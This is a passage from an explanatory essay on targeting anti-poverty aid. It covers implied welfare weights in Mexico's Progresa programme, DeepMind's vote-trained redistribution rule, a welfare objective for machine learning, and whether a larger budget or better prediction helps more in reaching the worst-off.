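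The researchers first estimate the effects with a causal forest, as in the Kenyan study. They then search for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely. For example, one household might gain 20% in consumption and another 10%. If the programme ranks them equally and nothing else matters, it implicitly gives the first household half the weight of the second.

They applied the method to Progresa, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of about $20 a month if their children attended school or their members visited a doctor regularly. The programme ranked households with a poverty score based on traits that predict low income. Its rollout was randomised, with 320 villages joining in 1998 and another 186 in 2000, so its effects could be estimated. The analysis covers 6,642 households with both young and school-age children.

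The score gave indigenous households 47% higher priority than otherwise similar ones. But the programme raised their consumption by so much more that an even higher priority was justified, so the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower for them. It implied a weight 5.7% higher for each additional household member, and slightly higher weights for poorer households.

The lower weight may have been unintentional. The designers built the score to find people with low incomes and may not have known who would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues describe their estimates as values consistent with a policy, which may differ from the values of the people who made it. Their method can reveal an unintended weight like this one, and the government can then decide whether to accept it.

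The researchers also asked 315 Mexican residents in 2021 how they would set priorities. The residents' weights for different households were mostly hard to distinguish from the programme's, but this is weak evidence of agreement. For indigenous households, the residents' answers were compatible with a weight anywhere from 17% lower to 7% higher. They valued preventing a child's sick day at 34% of a day's consumption, while the programme's ranking was compatible with a value of at most 2%. The residents seem to have given children's health more weight than it had in a score built on income.

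The next table shows the outcomes the researchers would expect if Progresa had helped the same number of households but ranked them differently. Each ranking in the last three rows keeps the implied weights on different kinds of household but is based on only one outcome.

| Basis of the ranking | Consumption, compared with the actual ranking | School days missed per child each month | Sick days per child each month |
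|---|---|---|---|
| Actual poverty score | 0 | 0.168 | 0.637 |
| Residents' priorities | +0.1% | 0.167 | 0.609 |
| Gains in schooling only | −0.3% | 0.140 | 0.647 |
| Gains in health only | −0.9% | 0.171 | 0.567 |
| Gains in consumption only | +2.2% | 0.165 | 0.635 |

Choosing households by their expected gains in health would reduce sick days by 11% and cost less than 1% of average consumption. Choosing them by their expected gains in schooling would favour richer households, which few people would want from an anti-poverty programme.

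The analyst still decides which outcomes to include. This formula leaves out pain, safety and life satisfaction, which amounts to assuming that the programme didn't affect them or that nobody cared about them. The method also needs a large experiment that includes the kinds of people a programme would normally turn away, and most governments have never run one.

### Training on people's votes

Another option is to let the people affected judge the result. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a team mostly from the AI company DeepMind trained a program to share out money in a way that a majority of players would vote for.

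In each round of the game, one player receives 10 coins and three others receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Players choose how much to put into a common fund and keep the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, then a rule divides it among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4, so each player earns most by contributing nothing, even though they would all do better if everyone contributed.

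The researchers started with three familiar rules. Suppose that the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the richest contributes 5 and the others contribute all 4. The fund of 17 grows to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian (1.6 times one's own contribution) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
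| Liberal egalitarian (by the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Training with live players would have been too slow, so the researchers used simulated ones:

1. They trained neural networks on data from about 4,000 earlier participants to imitate how people contribute.
2. They gave each simulated player a vote between two rules. The larger a player's total payout under one rule, relative to the coins they started with, the more likely they were to vote for it.
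3. A reinforcement learning program adjusted its own rule to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest competitor in earlier simulations.

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. New participants then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under another rule, and voted on which to use in a final paid block. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. When coins were divided most unequally, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, too close to half to show a preference.

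The learned rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. A second rule, trained with simulated players that only maximised their own earnings, shows why the researchers needed data on real behaviour. It gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, but when real people played, the richest soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. The original rule won 57.2% of votes against it.

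Voting lets players weigh fairness in a way that the AI Economist's count of coins does not. But only coins were at stake, and participants earned at most £8. Nobody in the game was ill, had extra costs or worked harder than anyone else, so players had no such differences to consider, whereas Indonesian villagers could take widowhood into account when ranking their neighbours.

A vote also doesn't measure wellbeing, because it shows which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. A rule that gives three players one more coin each and takes ten from the fourth could win by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" but think it is less serious when the poor outnumber the rich. It would be more serious for disabled people, who are usually a minority. The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the training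 objective, which would again require someone to decide who needs protecting.

The simulated votes in training depended only on payouts relative to starting coins. The program was therefore still learning from a measure of money, although the researchers had chosen that measure because it best predicted how people voted. People judged the rule directly only when they voted on the finished version.

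Related experiments have again measured success by resources. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a program to allocate a shared resource that players could return with interest or keep. The program increased the players' surplus by allocating more generously when resources were plentiful and temporarily giving less to players who kept everything. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reduces a learned policy for networks of players to simpler rules, which protect poorly connected players from poverty traps and redistribute resources away from the best connected.

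### Who supplies the welfare numbers?

The most direct correction is to train a model to maximise wellbeing itself. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, a position paper first released in 2025, propose that designers of systems that affect people should treat social welfare as a basic principle, alongside accuracy on new data. Their general objective is

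welfare = E[w(x) · u(x, y; π)],

where π is the policy that decides who gets what, u is the benefit to a person with traits x and outcome y, and w is the weight that a planner gives to that person.

Ordinary accuracy is a special case in which u is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and everyone has the same weight. A correct prediction about a comfortable family therefore counts as much as one about a hungry family. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Maximising accuracy ignores which students pass, how much passing would improve their lives, and whether those selected will take part.

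A planner also has to choose how to combine people's benefits. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 10 and 40, and another gives them 20 and 25.

| Welfare formula | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 22.5 |
| Geometric mean | 20 | 22.4 |
| Worst-off person only | 10 | 20 |

The first policy scores higher on the average, and the second scores higher on the other two formulas. Which formula to use is a question of values that a government can reasonably settle in public, but someone has to find out what the utilities are.

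People may exaggerate their needs to get help, so Rosenfeld and Xu suggest borrowing tools from economics, such as auctions, which can be designed so that people do best by bidding honestly. But a bid measures what someone is willing to pay, and a poor person can't bid as much as a rich person with the same need. Auctioning places in a clinic would therefore bring income back in as the measure of need.

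Rosenfeld and Xu accept that measuring welfare is "far from trivial" and that their approach can be criticised for requiring comparisons of utility between people. They also note that most studies in this area test their methods on simulated behaviour. Until better data on welfare are available, designers will probably use income or consumption for u. The AI Economist already used explicit social welfare functions, but its main one ignored labour.

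Even so, separating u from w is useful. The Indonesian villagers' rankings combined the two. If a formula stated them separately, a ministry could check its estimates of wellbeing against surveys and leave the weights to political debate.

### When a larger budget helps more than a better model

All these corrections take money and expertise that a government could instead use to help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. In their model, β is the share of people who count as worst-off and α is the share that a programme can screen for help. The programme's value V is the fraction of the worst-off that it reaches. They define the prediction-access ratio as

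PAR = (gain in V from more capacity) / (gain in V from better prediction).

The programme should expand whenever the ratio is greater than the cost of extra capacity divided by the cost of better prediction. If the two improvements cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours more capacity.

Suppose that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, and that a programme can screen 20% of people and wants to reach the worst-off 20%. If its predictions have an R² of 0.25, it reaches about 44% of them. Raising R² to 0.35 increases this to 49%, while screening 30% of people increases it to 58%. Before rounding, the second gain is about 2.5 times the first, so the extra capacity is the better choice unless it costs more than 2.5 times as much as the improvement in prediction.

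Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1 for small, equal increases in capacity and R² under three conditions: R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than that group. The ratio can be far higher if capacity is very small. Better prediction matters most when R² is near 0, because even a crude model is much better than choosing at random, or when R² is near 1 and capacity matches the size of the group, because small improvements can then remove the last mistakes.

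They tested this on German records of 274,515 jobseekers, using a model that predicted how long each would be unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, and screening the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells reached 56% of these long spells. To reach three-quarters of them, an employment office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer, which an office could make up for by screening a few more people.

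The result applies best where screening, such as an interview with a caseworker, is cheap and does no harm to people who turn out not to need help. It applies less well to cash aid, because paying another 10% of the population costs as much per person as paying the first 10%, unless everyone gets less. A better formula may then be worth paying for, particularly if a programme can reuse it for years.

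The calculation also assumes that the programme has the right target. The bell-curve model can show how much this matters if V now counts the people with the lowest wellbeing. If a programme knew everyone's income exactly, and income had a correlation of 0.5 with wellbeing, paying the poorest 20% would reach 44% of the 20% with the lowest wellbeing. At 0.17, the correlation between log income and life satisfaction in Killingsworth's American data, it would reach 27%, compared with 20% for a lottery. Noise in people's answers accounts for part of that low correlation, and income may be a better guide in poorer countries. Because the programme already knows income exactly, better prediction of income could not raise the 27%, but paying the poorest 30% would raise it to 39%.
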